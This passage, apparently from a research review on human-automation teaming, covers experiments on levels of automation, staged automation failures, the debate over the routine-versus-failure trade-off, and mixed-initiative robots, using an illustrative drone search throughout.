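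Throughout, the agent reported only completed tasks, so it probably gave less information when each task was longer. This reporting rule may have caused some of the rise in opacity.

A second factor would help separate these explanations. Each treatment would run once with only completion reports and once with a display of the agent's location, its block and its next destination. If opacity causes the errors, the display should prevent most of them in treatment 4 and make little difference in treatment 1, where the person orders every move. If the errors continue, the cause is more likely to be the lack of control or the agent's lack of information about its partner.

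### When the effect depends on the function

Blocks World gave the agent more and more of one job. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which Endsley and Kaber varied which functions the computer performed. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives more detail. Thirty students tried to eliminate boxes of different sizes and colours before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. Nobody could eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The ten levels of automation differed in whether the person, the computer or both handled monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

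Computer help with implementation produced the clearest benefit. Students handled considerably more boxes than under manual control when they devised the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry out their choices. They handled fewer when they and the computer generated the strategy together. The number handled did not differ significantly with who selected the option, but workload was lower and situation awareness higher when the computer took part in selecting. These results are for normal operation. The next section covers the failures that the experiment also included.

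No level was best on every measure. Students handled the most boxes at levels 2 and 3 but missed the fewest at levels 7 and 8. Some neighbouring levels also can't be ranked by degree of automation. At level 6, for example, the person and computer share both generating and selecting options, while at level 7 the computer generates them and the person selects. A graph of performance against level number would therefore not show the effect of more automation. Comparing levels that differ in only one function avoids this problem, and Kaber and Endsley did this for selection. However, the data are sparse, since thirty students with four 10-minute trials each provide an average of only 12 trials per level.

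### Experiments with AI agents

More recent experiments with AI agents also suggest that the effect of automation depends on which function is automated. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a language-model agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both and some could do neither.

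On average the four groups got between 47% and 56% of the tasks right, with no significant difference. The averages conceal opposite effects:

- In a currency exchange task the agent's plan was faulty. Nobody succeeded without editing it, and 10% to 13% succeeded with editing.
- In an alarm-setting task the plan was already correct. Among people who had no control over the steps, the option to edit the plan reduced success from 95% to 75%.
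- In a trip-planning task the plan was correct, but the agent often selected the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Control over the steps raised success from 6% to 23% among people who could not edit the plan.

People helped on tasks where the agent was weak, but sometimes did harm where it was already right. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model even then, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The overall result of such a comparison still depends on how many tasks of each kind it includes, so the drone test needs both searches in which the drones choose areas well and searches in which they choose badly.

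He and colleagues also found that 17 of the 121 people who could edit plans never did. A condition sets how much control people may use, so testers should record how much they actually use.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied how automation affects a person's understanding. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1 in the same editor. Students with the agent wrote more accurate code in less time, but then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When both groups had to extend their code with only the chatbot to help, they did about equally well.

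Random assignment makes this good evidence that the agent as a whole reduced understanding. It is less clear that autonomy was the reason, because the chatbot could not see the students' code and helped only with syntax. A closer comparison would use a chatbot that could read the code and suggest complete changes for students to type in themselves. The agent was also not fully autonomous, since students could accept or reject its edits. Students who accepted edits file by file understood their code better than those who let edits through automatically, but they also knew more about web programming to begin with.

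*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) varied human involvement more finely, testing seven arrangements in which an AI research agent took ten machine-learning topics from idea to finished paper. The human guidance for a given stage was the same in every arrangement that covered it. Papers averaged 4.03 out of 10 with no human involvement, 7.27 with guidance at six important decision points and 5.19 with a person involved at every stage. The proposed explanation is that approvals at unimportant stages added noise, but the experiment did not test this separately.

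The targeted arrangement's lead is large enough to take seriously, although the test covered only ten topics and some runs produced no valid paper. The smaller gaps are weaker evidence. In a separate test on the same topics, the agent ran three times per topic without human involvement, and the best paper for each topic scored 5.62 on average. Picking the best of three attempts raised the score more than involving a person at every stage did. Testers of such agents should run each condition several times on every task and count all the runs.

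## Testing what happens when the automation fails

A test in which the automation always works favours the most automated design, because the person's skill and attention add little to the result while the machine does its part correctly. Watching less closely and losing practice do no harm until the machine makes a mistake. If the routine-failure trade-off holds, that harm grows with the amount of automation, and a test without failures would measure only the benefits of automation.

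Waiting for failures to happen on their own rarely works. If the drones' choice of areas went badly wrong in 1 search out of 200 (an invented rate), a test of 20 searches would have only about a 10% chance of including such a search. Testers therefore stage failures, and how they stage them can change which design looks better.

### Designing a failure trial

A machine can stop working, give wrong advice, or make an error without any sign that something is wrong. The table gives an illustrative example of each from the drone search.

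| Failure | Staged event | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | The drones stop choosing areas, and an alarm sounds | Take over the choosing |
| Wrong advice | A drone proposes an area that another drone has just searched | Reject the proposal |
| Silent error | A drone films the walker, but the software marks nothing | Spot the walker in the video unaided |

A failure that sets off an alarm mostly tests how well the operator can take over, because the alarm makes the loss of function hard to miss. A silent error mostly tests whether the operator notices anything. An operator whose drones choose their own areas might hear the alarm at once but then need a minute to work out which areas are left.

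Some automation failures can occur only in certain versions of a design. A drone can't propose a bad area in the version where the operator chooses alone, but the tester can set up the same situation and count how often operators send a drone to an area that another drone has just searched. Without that count, the tester might blame the automation every time an operator accepts a bad proposal, even if operators make the same mistake just as often alone.

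The tester also has to decide how many failures each person will experience. A person can experience a first unexpected failure only once, because afterwards they know that the automation can fail and what a failure looks like. In *How Can I Trust You*, a driving experiment, trust in the automation fell after the first failure and was rising again 10 seconds after the end of the second. But drivers whose trust has recovered still remember the failures, so a later one will surprise them less.

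Comparing first failures requires different people for each version. With 24 operators split evenly across four versions of the drone search (invented numbers), the project would get six first failures per version. If every operator instead worked under all four versions, with one failure in each, it would get 96 failures, but 72 of them would come from people who had already seen one. Those later failures are still useful if the tester analyses them separately. They are more realistic for a system that fails every week, while first failures matter more for a system that may run for a year without trouble.

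How long the automation works reliably before it fails also matters, because people may check it less the longer it succeeds. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) used air traffic control automation that handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly over 90 minutes. Participants had good reason to keep checking it because it failed about once every 15 minutes, so the results may not apply to automation that almost never fails. A longer reliable period also makes people more tired and more practised, so a tester who varies it should include a group that does the task by hand for the same length of time.

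Participants who know that a failure is coming will probably do better than operators in service. Telling participants nothing can also be unrealistic if real operators will learn the system's limits in training. It is sensible to tell participants what operators will be told, and to keep the test from revealing when the failure will happen. Griffiths and colleagues paused the task every three minutes to ask about workload and trust, but only a fifth of the pauses came before a failure, so participants could not reliably use a pause to predict one. The display also continued to show the automation as active when it failed.

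Finally, the tester has to define recovery. The operator must notice the failure, work out what is wrong, take over, and bring performance back to normal, and a design may speed up one of these steps while slowing another. Griffiths and colleagues measured the share of missed conflicts that participants resolved and how long they took to resolve them. Both measures are necessary because people who never notice a failure have no response time. Suppose that 9 of 10 operators spot the unmarked walker in one version of the drone search, after 40 seconds on average, and 5 of 10 do in another, after 25 seconds. The average time favours the second version, even though half its operators missed the walker. One solution is to count the operators who recover before a deadline set by the task, such as the moment the drone leaves the area.

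Tests should also include failures at both busy and quiet times. For each one-point rise in workload above their own average on a ten-point scale, participants in the air traffic experiment were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed.

### Evidence for the trade-off

The main evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments, the same experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised for relying mostly on students. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then on each outcome. Versions that did not differ significantly on an outcome shared a rank.

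They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical). An invented example shows how it works. Three versions of the drone search, in order of increasing automation, have the operator choose areas, the drone propose them, and the drones choose them. Only the last is significantly faster than the others. Of the three possible pairs of versions, two put the more automated version ahead, none puts it behind, and one is a tie. With the usual correction for ties, tau is

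τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs untied on automation × pairs untied on speed) = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

Averaging the taus across experiments gave these results:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |
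| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −.242 | .056 |

Return to manual control means that the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand. Consistent with the trade-off, more automation was associated with better routine performance and, less clearly, lower workload, but also with worse recovery and poorer awareness.

The evidence for better routine performance is much stronger than the evidence for worse manual recovery. Twelve of the 16 experiments on routine performance had positive taus, while five of the nine on manual recovery had negative ones. Tau measures only how consistently the rankings agree, so a design that reliably slows recovery by one second could get the same tau as one that slows it by one minute. A project therefore can't use −.337 to estimate how much a design will slow recovery from a failure. Because differences that fell short of significance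 were counted as ties, small experiments may also have hidden some real effects.

The situation awareness result also has a measurement problem. Some experiments asked participants directly what was happening. For others, Onnasch and colleagues counted errors such as following wrong advice, or overlooking an event that the automation had missed, as signs of poor awareness. Those errors are themselves failures to cope with faulty automation, so they aren't independent evidence that losing awareness makes people cope badly.

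A single ranking of automation levels can also hide effects that depend on which function is automated. In Endsley and Kaber's box-elimination experiment, computer help with carrying out decisions was the most useful kind in normal operation, but people who had no part in carrying them out recovered worse when the automation failed. The experiment's tau for manual recovery was still only .025, because a ranking of all ten levels mixes that function with the others.

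Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger, and proposed a boundary between analysing information and selecting actions. In the six experiments with designs on both sides of this boundary, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for manual recovery. They argue that people who choose the actions themselves keep up with the situation, which helps them when they have to take over.

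This matters for the drone project because its two candidate designs differ in who chooses the areas. But only two of the six experiments measured manual recovery, with taus of −.816 and −1, and Onnasch and colleagues found the pattern by searching results they already had. The boundary is a good hypothesis to test, but there is too little evidence for it to decide a design.

### The nuclear simulator dispute

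Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole control room and plant. Eight crews used one manual and three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system. In each scenario, the crew tested 16 pilot valves in the plant's pressure relief system, and one failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open. The crew could solve the problem by closing a separate block valve. Two later disturbances, the second an automatic reactor shutdown, made the stuck valve relevant again.

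Crews handled the stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not differ significantly. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. However, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports that in their own ratings operators felt they cooperated less well with the more automated versions and were more out of the loop.

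Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the wrong component had failed. The valve was part of the plant, while the procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working. A more automated aid might well help crews manage faults better, as long as the aid itself does not fail. A proper test would have made the procedure system unavailable or had it suggest a wrong step.

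This is a good objection, though the plant and the aid were less separate than it suggests. The stuck valve kept the conditions for the next step from being met, so the automated procedure could not continue. Endsley, who sided with Wickens and colleagues on most other points in 2024, thought the event was representative of many real automation failures. Even if she was right, the crews never faced a procedure system that misled them.

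Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine and failure conditions. An earlier experiment described in the Jamieson and Skraaning slides partly fills this gap. In that experiment, more automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect awareness, workload or performance during failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

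The awareness measure is the weakest part of the nuclear study. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been and were scored on whether they agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that interrupting a realistic scenario to ask questions would disturb the work, and that experienced operators keep a running memory of events. These points explain why they chose the measure, but don't show that it captures what operators knew while the valve was stuck. They also note that the meta-analysis used a loose standard for what counted as awareness, which is true and weakens both sides' claims about awareness.

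The last major objection concerned statistical power, the chance that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size. Eight crews may be too few, a problem covered in the later section on sample size. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70), with a stated power of .94. This makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule out effects smaller than the one assumed in the power calculation.

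Endsley raised a problem in 2024 that more data of the same kind would not solve. Each crew worked through four scenarios, all with a stuck valve, so crews probably expected trouble after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order and that many crews still failed to find the block-valve solution or found it late. Randomising keeps practice from systematically favouring one version, but it doesn't stop crews from expecting a stuck valve by the fourth scenario. Only a crew's first scenario could test its response to an unexpected failure, and with eight crews and four versions, there are on average two such observations per version.

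Endsley also classed 58% of the 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents on one list as problems of lost awareness or being out of the loop. These cases show that experienced professionals can lose track of automated systems outside the laboratory. The list can't show that more automation makes this more likely, because it leaves out flights on which pilots recovered and flights on which automation prevented an accident.

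Other studies in realistic settings have not settled the matter. The slides list six experiments, and none of those that measured performance after a failure found a significant decline as automation increased. Endsley replied that some were very small. In one, the six participants tended to respond more slowly with more automation when it was unreliable (p = .16). In another, 20 air traffic controllers detected conflicts better with a working aid (p = .01). When the aid failed, they did somewhat worse than under manual control, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .14).

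Endsley also argued that the trade-off concerns probabilities, so a few experiments without an effect do not refute it. This is fair, but a prediction that no single negative result can refute gives a project little guidance about its own system. The nuclear study does not refute the trade-off, because the procedure system never gave wrong help and few of the failures could have surprised the crews. The study does, however, make it unsafe to assume that an effect seen among students in simple tasks will appear among trained crews. Wickens and colleagues themselves accept that the question is open for complex real work, so a project that needs the answer for its own system has to stage the failures itself.

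### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement over the stuck valve led to a wider one. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Under a narrow definition, the automation suddenly stops for no apparent reason. Under a broad one, any unwelcome behaviour counts, and it becomes hard to say what an experiment has tested. They reviewed three aviation events that do not fit the narrow definition and proposed three groups of failure:

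- Elementary failures, in which a part of the automation itself breaks down, for example when it loses power.
- Systemic failures, which come from the way connected systems work together. A faulty sensor may feed wrong data to software that then responds to them exactly as designed.
- Breakdowns in the interaction with people, for example when the automation enters a mode that the operator doesn't know about.

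In the drone search, an elementary failure might be a crash of the software that chooses which areas to search. A systemic failure might start with a faulty position sensor, which causes the map to show an area as searched when the drone flew over the next valley. The operator may respond very differently to the two, because the crash is obvious but the incorrect map could lead them to stop looking where the walker is.

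Few experiments include failures like the faulty sensor. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez sorted the failures used in research on driving automation into these groups and found only two studies with systemic failures. Most studies used unexpected modes or a sudden need for the driver to take over. Systemic failures take more work to stage, because the tester has to simulate the sensors and connections as well as the automation's final output.

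Several of the 15 published commentaries questioned whether sorting failures is the right task. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) offered a complementary classification and noted that operators will see any loss of the automation's help as an automation failure, whatever the technical cause. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, pointed to the limits of the concept of automation failure as the system's boundaries expand. According to *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), the main task is to specify how the interface conveys what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and an accident still follows.

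Endsley's most important objection for testing is that the list of failures mixes causes with effects, and that there is no evidence people respond differently to each type. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that this evidence is missing and have begun simulator experiments on systemic failures to look for it. Until there are results, a tester can use the list to check for overlooked failures, but can't assume that one example from each group will cover the ways operators might respond. It is more useful to describe each staged failure by what the operator could see, what the automation continued to do, and what the operator had to do about it, which would at least let two laboratories tell whether they had tested the same thing.

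### Failures at a lower and a higher degree of automation

A more recent experiment shows that the effect of a failure depends heavily on which part of the automation fails. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure Detection*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) had 192 people look for conflicts in simulated air traffic control, where a conflict is a pair of aircraft that will come too close unless someone intervenes. The lower degree of automation highlighted conflicts and near misses but left participants to resolve the conflicts, while the higher degree resolved conflicts by itself. Each participant used one or both kinds and experienced a single failure.

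The table compares how often participants missed the failure, with the group that had only the higher degree as the reference.

| Automation provided | What failed | Share of participants who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | Reference group |
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
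| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting continued to work, participants who had it noticed the failure of the resolving automation 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had only the resolving automation. But when the highlighting failed too, they did worse than people who had never had it. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to show them where to look.

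The bottom row is the most surprising. The trade-off in its simplest form predicts more trouble when the higher degree of automation fails, but far more people missed the failure of the lower one. Highlighting is part of the analysis of information, which is on the supposedly safer side of the proposed boundary. The result does not overturn the meta-analysis, which covered many tasks and mostly measured how well people took over after a breakdown. But it does show that testers can't assume a design will fail safely just because the person still makes the decisions.

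Griffiths and colleagues, from the same university, got a different result with similar automation. Their 204 students each used either highlighting or automatic resolving, and each met six failures. Those with highlighting resolved the missed conflicts 12.1 seconds sooner, and the two groups did not differ significantly in the share they resolved. The number of failures may explain why the results differed. After one or two conflicts that were not highlighted, participants had reason to check the other aircraft as well, while Bowden's participants had no such warning. This is only a likely explanation, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the regular pauses for questions. Analysing the first of the six failures separately would help test it.

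For the drone search, these results suggest that the image software may be a greater risk than the choice of areas. The software's marks direct the operator's eyes in both candidate designs, so a comparison that made only the area choices fail would not reveal this risk. The project could include one case in which a drone films the walker but the software does not mark him, and show the same footage to a second group of operators who work without any marks. Without that group, the tester could not tell whether operators missed the walker because they relied on the marks or because a person watching four videos would usually miss him.

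## Testing designs in which either side can take the initiative

In the experiments described so far, the tester set how much the machine would do and mostly kept that fixed for the whole trial. Under mixed initiative, the team decides this as it works. In an invented example, two operators try the same mixed-initiative version of the drone search. One lets the drones choose areas for 12 of the 15 minutes, the other for 3. Both are in the same experimental condition but receive very different amounts of automation, at different times.

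Testers can still compare the mixed-initiative condition with others, because they control who is allowed to switch. Comparing operators within the condition is riskier. If those who let the drones choose for longer also found the walker sooner, the drones may have helped, or the operators may have handed over control because their searches were already going well. If the mixed-initiative version performs best overall, the team may have used more automation or used it at better moments. The project needs to know which, because drones that always choose are simpler to build than drones that judge when to take over.

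### Conditions to compare

A full comparison has four conditions, which the table applies to the drone search.

| Condition | Who chooses the areas (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Fixed manual | The operator, throughout |
| Fixed autonomous | The drones, throughout |
| Human initiative | Either, but only the operator can switch |
| Mixed initiative | Either, and a drone can also take the choice after waiting 30 seconds for an area, or hand it back when it can't rank the areas left |

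Switching is worthwhile only if human initiative outperforms the better of the two fixed conditions, and letting the drones switch too is worthwhile only if mixed initiative outperforms human initiative. A tester who compares mixed initiative only with the manual condition may credit switching for a gain that full automation would also have produced. Some experiments add robot initiative, in which only the machine can switch, to measure how much the person's ability to switch contributes.

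The trials also need events that favour each side for a while, such as the radio news and busy periods described earlier, so that both sides have a reason to switch.

### Two experiments with a remotely driven robot

In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) built events of both kinds into a simulated course. The operator drove a small wheeled robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze-like arena and back, seeing only a map and the robot's camera view. They could steer with a joypad or click a point on the map and let the robot drive there.

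In one part of the arena, the simulator added random noise to the robot's laser scanner, which made the robot worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. When the robot was in another part, the experimenter put ten cards beside the operator. Each card showed two three-dimensional objects, and the operator had to say whether they were the same object rotated or mirror images. The operator faced both the noise and the cards once on the way out and once on the way back, and was told to prioritize the cards over driving.

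The robot's switching software compared its speed towards the goal with the speed an ideal driver would manage. A route planner supplied the ideal speed from a map without noise or unexpected obstacles. The software then smoothed the gap so that a brief pause would not trigger a switch:

smoothed error = 0.06 × current error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error

The current error could not exceed 0.1 metres per second, its value when the robot made no progress. If the robot stops, the smoothed error reaches only 0.027 after 5 updates and passes the switching threshold of 0.07 on the 20th. Chiou and colleagues chose this threshold and the smoothing factor of 0.06 by replaying drives from an earlier experiment and finding the settings that best reproduced the operators' switches. The settings therefore reflect when operators switched, which may not have been when they should have.

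In a pilot study, this rule switched far too often. The final version replaced the sharp threshold with overlapping grades of small, medium and large error. It also never switched while the robot was reversing, because a driver who is backing up is probably getting out of a tight spot. An alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announced each switch.

Sixteen people drove the course under mixed initiative and robot initiative. Chiou and colleagues reused the same people's human-initiative results from seven months earlier. A second experiment, with 12 people and a real robot, compared manual driving with human and mixed initiative. The table gives the averages for both experiments.

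| Experiment and condition | Driving time (seconds) | Workload rating | Switches per trial | Switches started by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: human initiative | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 | None |
| Simulated: robot initiative | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Simulated: mixed initiative | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 | 1.3 |
| Real: manual driving | 366.3 | 38.9 | None | None |
| Real: human initiative | 327.9 | 25.9 | 9.1 | None |
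| Real: mixed initiative | 349.5 | 29.9 | 15.1 | 3.4 |

In the simulator, mixed initiative beat human initiative by 44 seconds, with a lower workload. But every participant had driven the course months before, so practice could explain the gain, as Chiou and colleagues acknowledge. The robot started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and for four of the 16 participants it started none. It might still have helped by being ready to step in. One participant said that if the robot was neglected, "at least it will do something meaningful", and people finished the cards as fast as when they weren't driving at all, though practice could equally explain that speed.

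The second experiment removed most of this problem by having each person drive the robot under all three conditions, in rotated order. The robot had to visit three search areas on one floor of a university building. In each area, the operator noted a hazard sign and a stuffed animal (a meerkat stood for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one), then marked both on a paper floor plan after leaving. A box missing from the robot's map narrowed one doorway, and shiny surfaces interfered with its laser.

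This time human initiative was the fastest, and significantly faster than manual driving. Mixed initiative did not differ significantly from either. The large advantage seen in the simulator was gone, but with 12 people this doesn't show that mixed initiative is worse than human initiative. The experiment had no fixed autonomous condition, so it can't show whether switching worked better than leaving the robot to drive itself.

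Chiou and colleagues blame conflicts over control. Some operators drove closer to a sign to read it, and others struggled to get past the box. The planner's expected route still led to the middle of the room, so the error grew and the software took over. The operator, who had not finished, took control back. The software could not act again for a couple of seconds after each switch, but the conflicts lasted longer. Several participants called the software intrusive, although many said they generally trusted it.

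The switch counts fit this account. Operators started about 11.7 switches per trial under mixed initiative, 2.6 more than under human initiative, as expected if they were often undoing the 3.4 that the robot started. Operators also took longer when the robot started more switches (a correlation of .68). The conflicts may have slowed them down, or the software may have stepped in more often for operators who were already struggling. A longer drive also leaves more time for switches, so switches per minute would have been a better measure.

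*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, 2022) tested a switcher that also takes account of what the operator is trying to do and whether the operator is available. In a simulated disaster, it produced fewer conflicts and collisions than the earlier switcher. This is good evidence that a better switching rule reduces conflict, but it doesn't show that the rule works better than leaving all the switching to the operator.

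### Yoked controls

Unlike these comparisons, a yoked control separates the effect of good timing from the effect of the amount of help. The tester pairs two participants, records when switches occur in the first one's trial, and imposes the same schedule on the second, regardless of what is happening in that trial. Both participants get the same amount of automation and the same number of switches, but only the first gets the switches in response to events.

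Suppose the search takes 19 minutes when the operator always chooses, 14 when the drones always choose, 12 under mixed initiative and 15 for the yoked operators. Mixed initiative saves 7 minutes over the manual condition. The yoked operators save 4 minutes with the same help at arbitrary moments, so the other 3 come from timing. Badly timed switching would also be a minute slower than always letting the drones choose.

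Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) used this method in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* because a system that switches in response to the person might look good only by switching often. In earlier work, pilots had tracked a moving target better when the automation switched on and off every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60.

One experiment compared three groups of 12 people. For the first group, software estimated engagement from electrical activity at the scalp. It automated a tracking task when engagement was above the person's baseline and handed the task back when engagement fell below it. The second group got the same switching schedules as the first, and the third got random schedules with a similar number of switches. The first group had lower tracking error and lower workload than both of the others, which is consistent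 with a benefit from timing the switches to each person's engagement.

The result did not hold up well in a busier task. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested a similar system with people who also had to manage fuel tanks and watch gauges for faults. The 36 participants they analysed performed about equally well whether the switches followed their own brain activity or someone else's. After these two experiments, it is still unclear whether timing the switches this way helps when people have several things to do.

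In a second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let people automate the tracking themselves for 10 seconds at a time by pressing the space bar. They managed the fuel worse than their yoked partners and rated their workload higher (73.5 against 60.5), probably because deciding when to switch is itself a task. This is an argument for letting the machine take some of the initiative, but it also complicates the yoked comparison. The partner gets automation that isn't timed to their own needs but doesn't have to decide when to switch, so the difference between the two people combines both effects.

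Replaying a person's own schedule without giving them control would help to separate the effect of control from the effect of the schedule. In *Control over sampling boosts numerical evidence processing in human decisions from experience*, half the participants controlled how they sampled number sequences to make decisions, then worked through an exact replay without control. None reported noticing the repetition. A drone operator would notice a repeated search, so the tester would need a second search over different ground, with the important events at the same minutes.

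Yoking can also fail if the borrowed schedule happens to suit the partner, as *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement*, a trial of adaptive help in a learning game, points out. This is a serious risk in a simulator, where participants usually meet the same events in the same order. In the robot arena, the laser noise always began in the same place, so a partner driving at a similar speed would have received many of the switches at about the right time. The comparison would then understate the benefit of timing. Moving the events for the second member of each pair fixes this.

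Yoked groups require extra participants, so a project may want to add one only after it has found a benefit to explain. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface* argues that when learners choose their own practice order, a random order is the better first comparison, and a yoked group becomes useful once the learners' choices have produced better results than the random order. For the drones, the first comparison would be with the fixed and human-initiative versions.

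*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, reports moderate gains in performance and lower workload from automation that adapts during a task. It is not a sound basis for a project's decisions because it gives only approximate averages, does not list the studies, and omits the figures for how much their results varied, although its method section says it will include them. It also combines comparisons against manual work with comparisons against fixed automation, which answer different questions.

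### Negotiating over the next step

A machine can also take the initiative by talking. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, built MICoBot, a household robot that discusses with a person who should do each step of a job. It assigns steps by comparing costs. The robot's cost is the time it expects to need, including time lost to failures. The person's cost is

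expected time × 10 ÷ estimated chance that the person will agree

To decide whether to ask for help with a step, the robot compares its own time with the person's time, which is multiplied by 10 to give human effort more weight and divided by the chance that the person will agree. Suppose a step would take the person 12 seconds and the robot 200 (invented figures). If the person has an 80% chance of agreeing, the person's weighted time is 150 seconds and the robot asks for help. If a refusal lowers the chance to 25%, the weighted time rises to 480 seconds and the robot tries the step itself. When the robot can't do a step at all, it explains why and proposes a way to split the work.

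Eighteen people each worked with MICoBot and with a robot run by a language model alone, on one of three jobs: opening and pouring out a package, assembling a toy car, or packing a gift box. Teams finished 78% of the jobs with MICoBot and 28% with the language-model robot. Initiative passed between person and robot 2.4 times per trial with MICoBot and 1.1 times with the language-model robot.

MICoBot made 2.9 requests for help per trial. People accepted 55% of them at first and 86% after the robot negotiated. With the comparison robot, which made only 0.9 requests per trial, acceptance rose from 70% to 75%. The rise from 55% to 86% occurred within MICoBot's own trials, so it doesn't measure how much more persuasive MICoBot was than the other robot. Some people might also have agreed to a second request however the robot phrased it.

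The two robots differed in more than dialogue, which weakens Yu and colleagues' conclusion from these figures that mixed-initiative dialogue is critical to success. MICoBot had a model, trained in simulation, that estimated which steps it could do. The comparison robot had no such model and kept assigning itself steps it couldn't do, such as putting the lid on the box. People also helped MICoBot more, doing 40% of the steps with it and 18% with the other robot.

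To account for the difference in help, Yu and colleagues calculated what would happen if people did the same share of the steps, chosen at random. MICoBot still did better, even though the calculation assumed a fully willing person and robot skills that never failed. This resembles yoking, but random assignment is a weak baseline when the robot can't do some of the steps.

A test with simulated people comes closer to isolating initiative. The full system succeeded in 51 of 80 trials. It succeeded in 46 when only the robot could start a conversation, and in 4 when only the person could. Letting the robot ask for help clearly mattered, because otherwise it had no way past a step it couldn't do. The five-trial difference between the full system and the robot-only version could easily be chance, so the experiment gives little evidence that letting the person start a conversation also mattered.

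### The same help at a different time

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the timing of help from its amount and content. Their 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles on a budget that shrank by one cent per second and by five cents for each move the AI made. A third had no AI. Another third pressed a button when they wanted help and chose how many moves the AI should make. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, for example to get five moves whenever they had been idle for 10 seconds. Both kinds of help came from the same algorithm, which always found the shortest solution.

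People paused for 4.7 seconds on average before pressing the button, while the timer's help came after 7.3 seconds. The amount of help was similar, at 24 moves per assisted puzzle with the button and 21 with the timer. All three groups got about equally far with the puzzles. People rated the timer's help as more useful, at 5.0 out of 7 against 4.1 for the button's, but the difference was not significant (p = .097) until Luo and colleagues adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got.

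That adjustment is shaky, because the kind of help could have affected both of those things. The amounts of help were also similar only because people happened to choose similar amounts. The experimenters could have controlled the amount by giving each timer user the same number of moves as a paired button user. The experiment gives a tentative reason to think people may like help better when they don't have to ask for it, but no sign that this improves their results.

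### Logging who took control

An average time and a total number of switches would not have revealed the conflicts in the university building. The next section covers general measures of coordination, but a mixed-initiative test needs its own log.

| What to log | Example from the drone search (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Who started each switch, and why | Drone 2 takes the choice after waiting 30 seconds |
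| How long each side then held control | The drones choose for 8 seconds |
| Reversals, in which the other side undoes a switch | The operator takes the choice back |
| Overrides, in which one side cancels the other's action without taking control | The operator recalls drone 2 but lets the drones go on choosing |
| Refusals, including requests that get no answer | Drone 3 offers the choice back and the operator ignores it |

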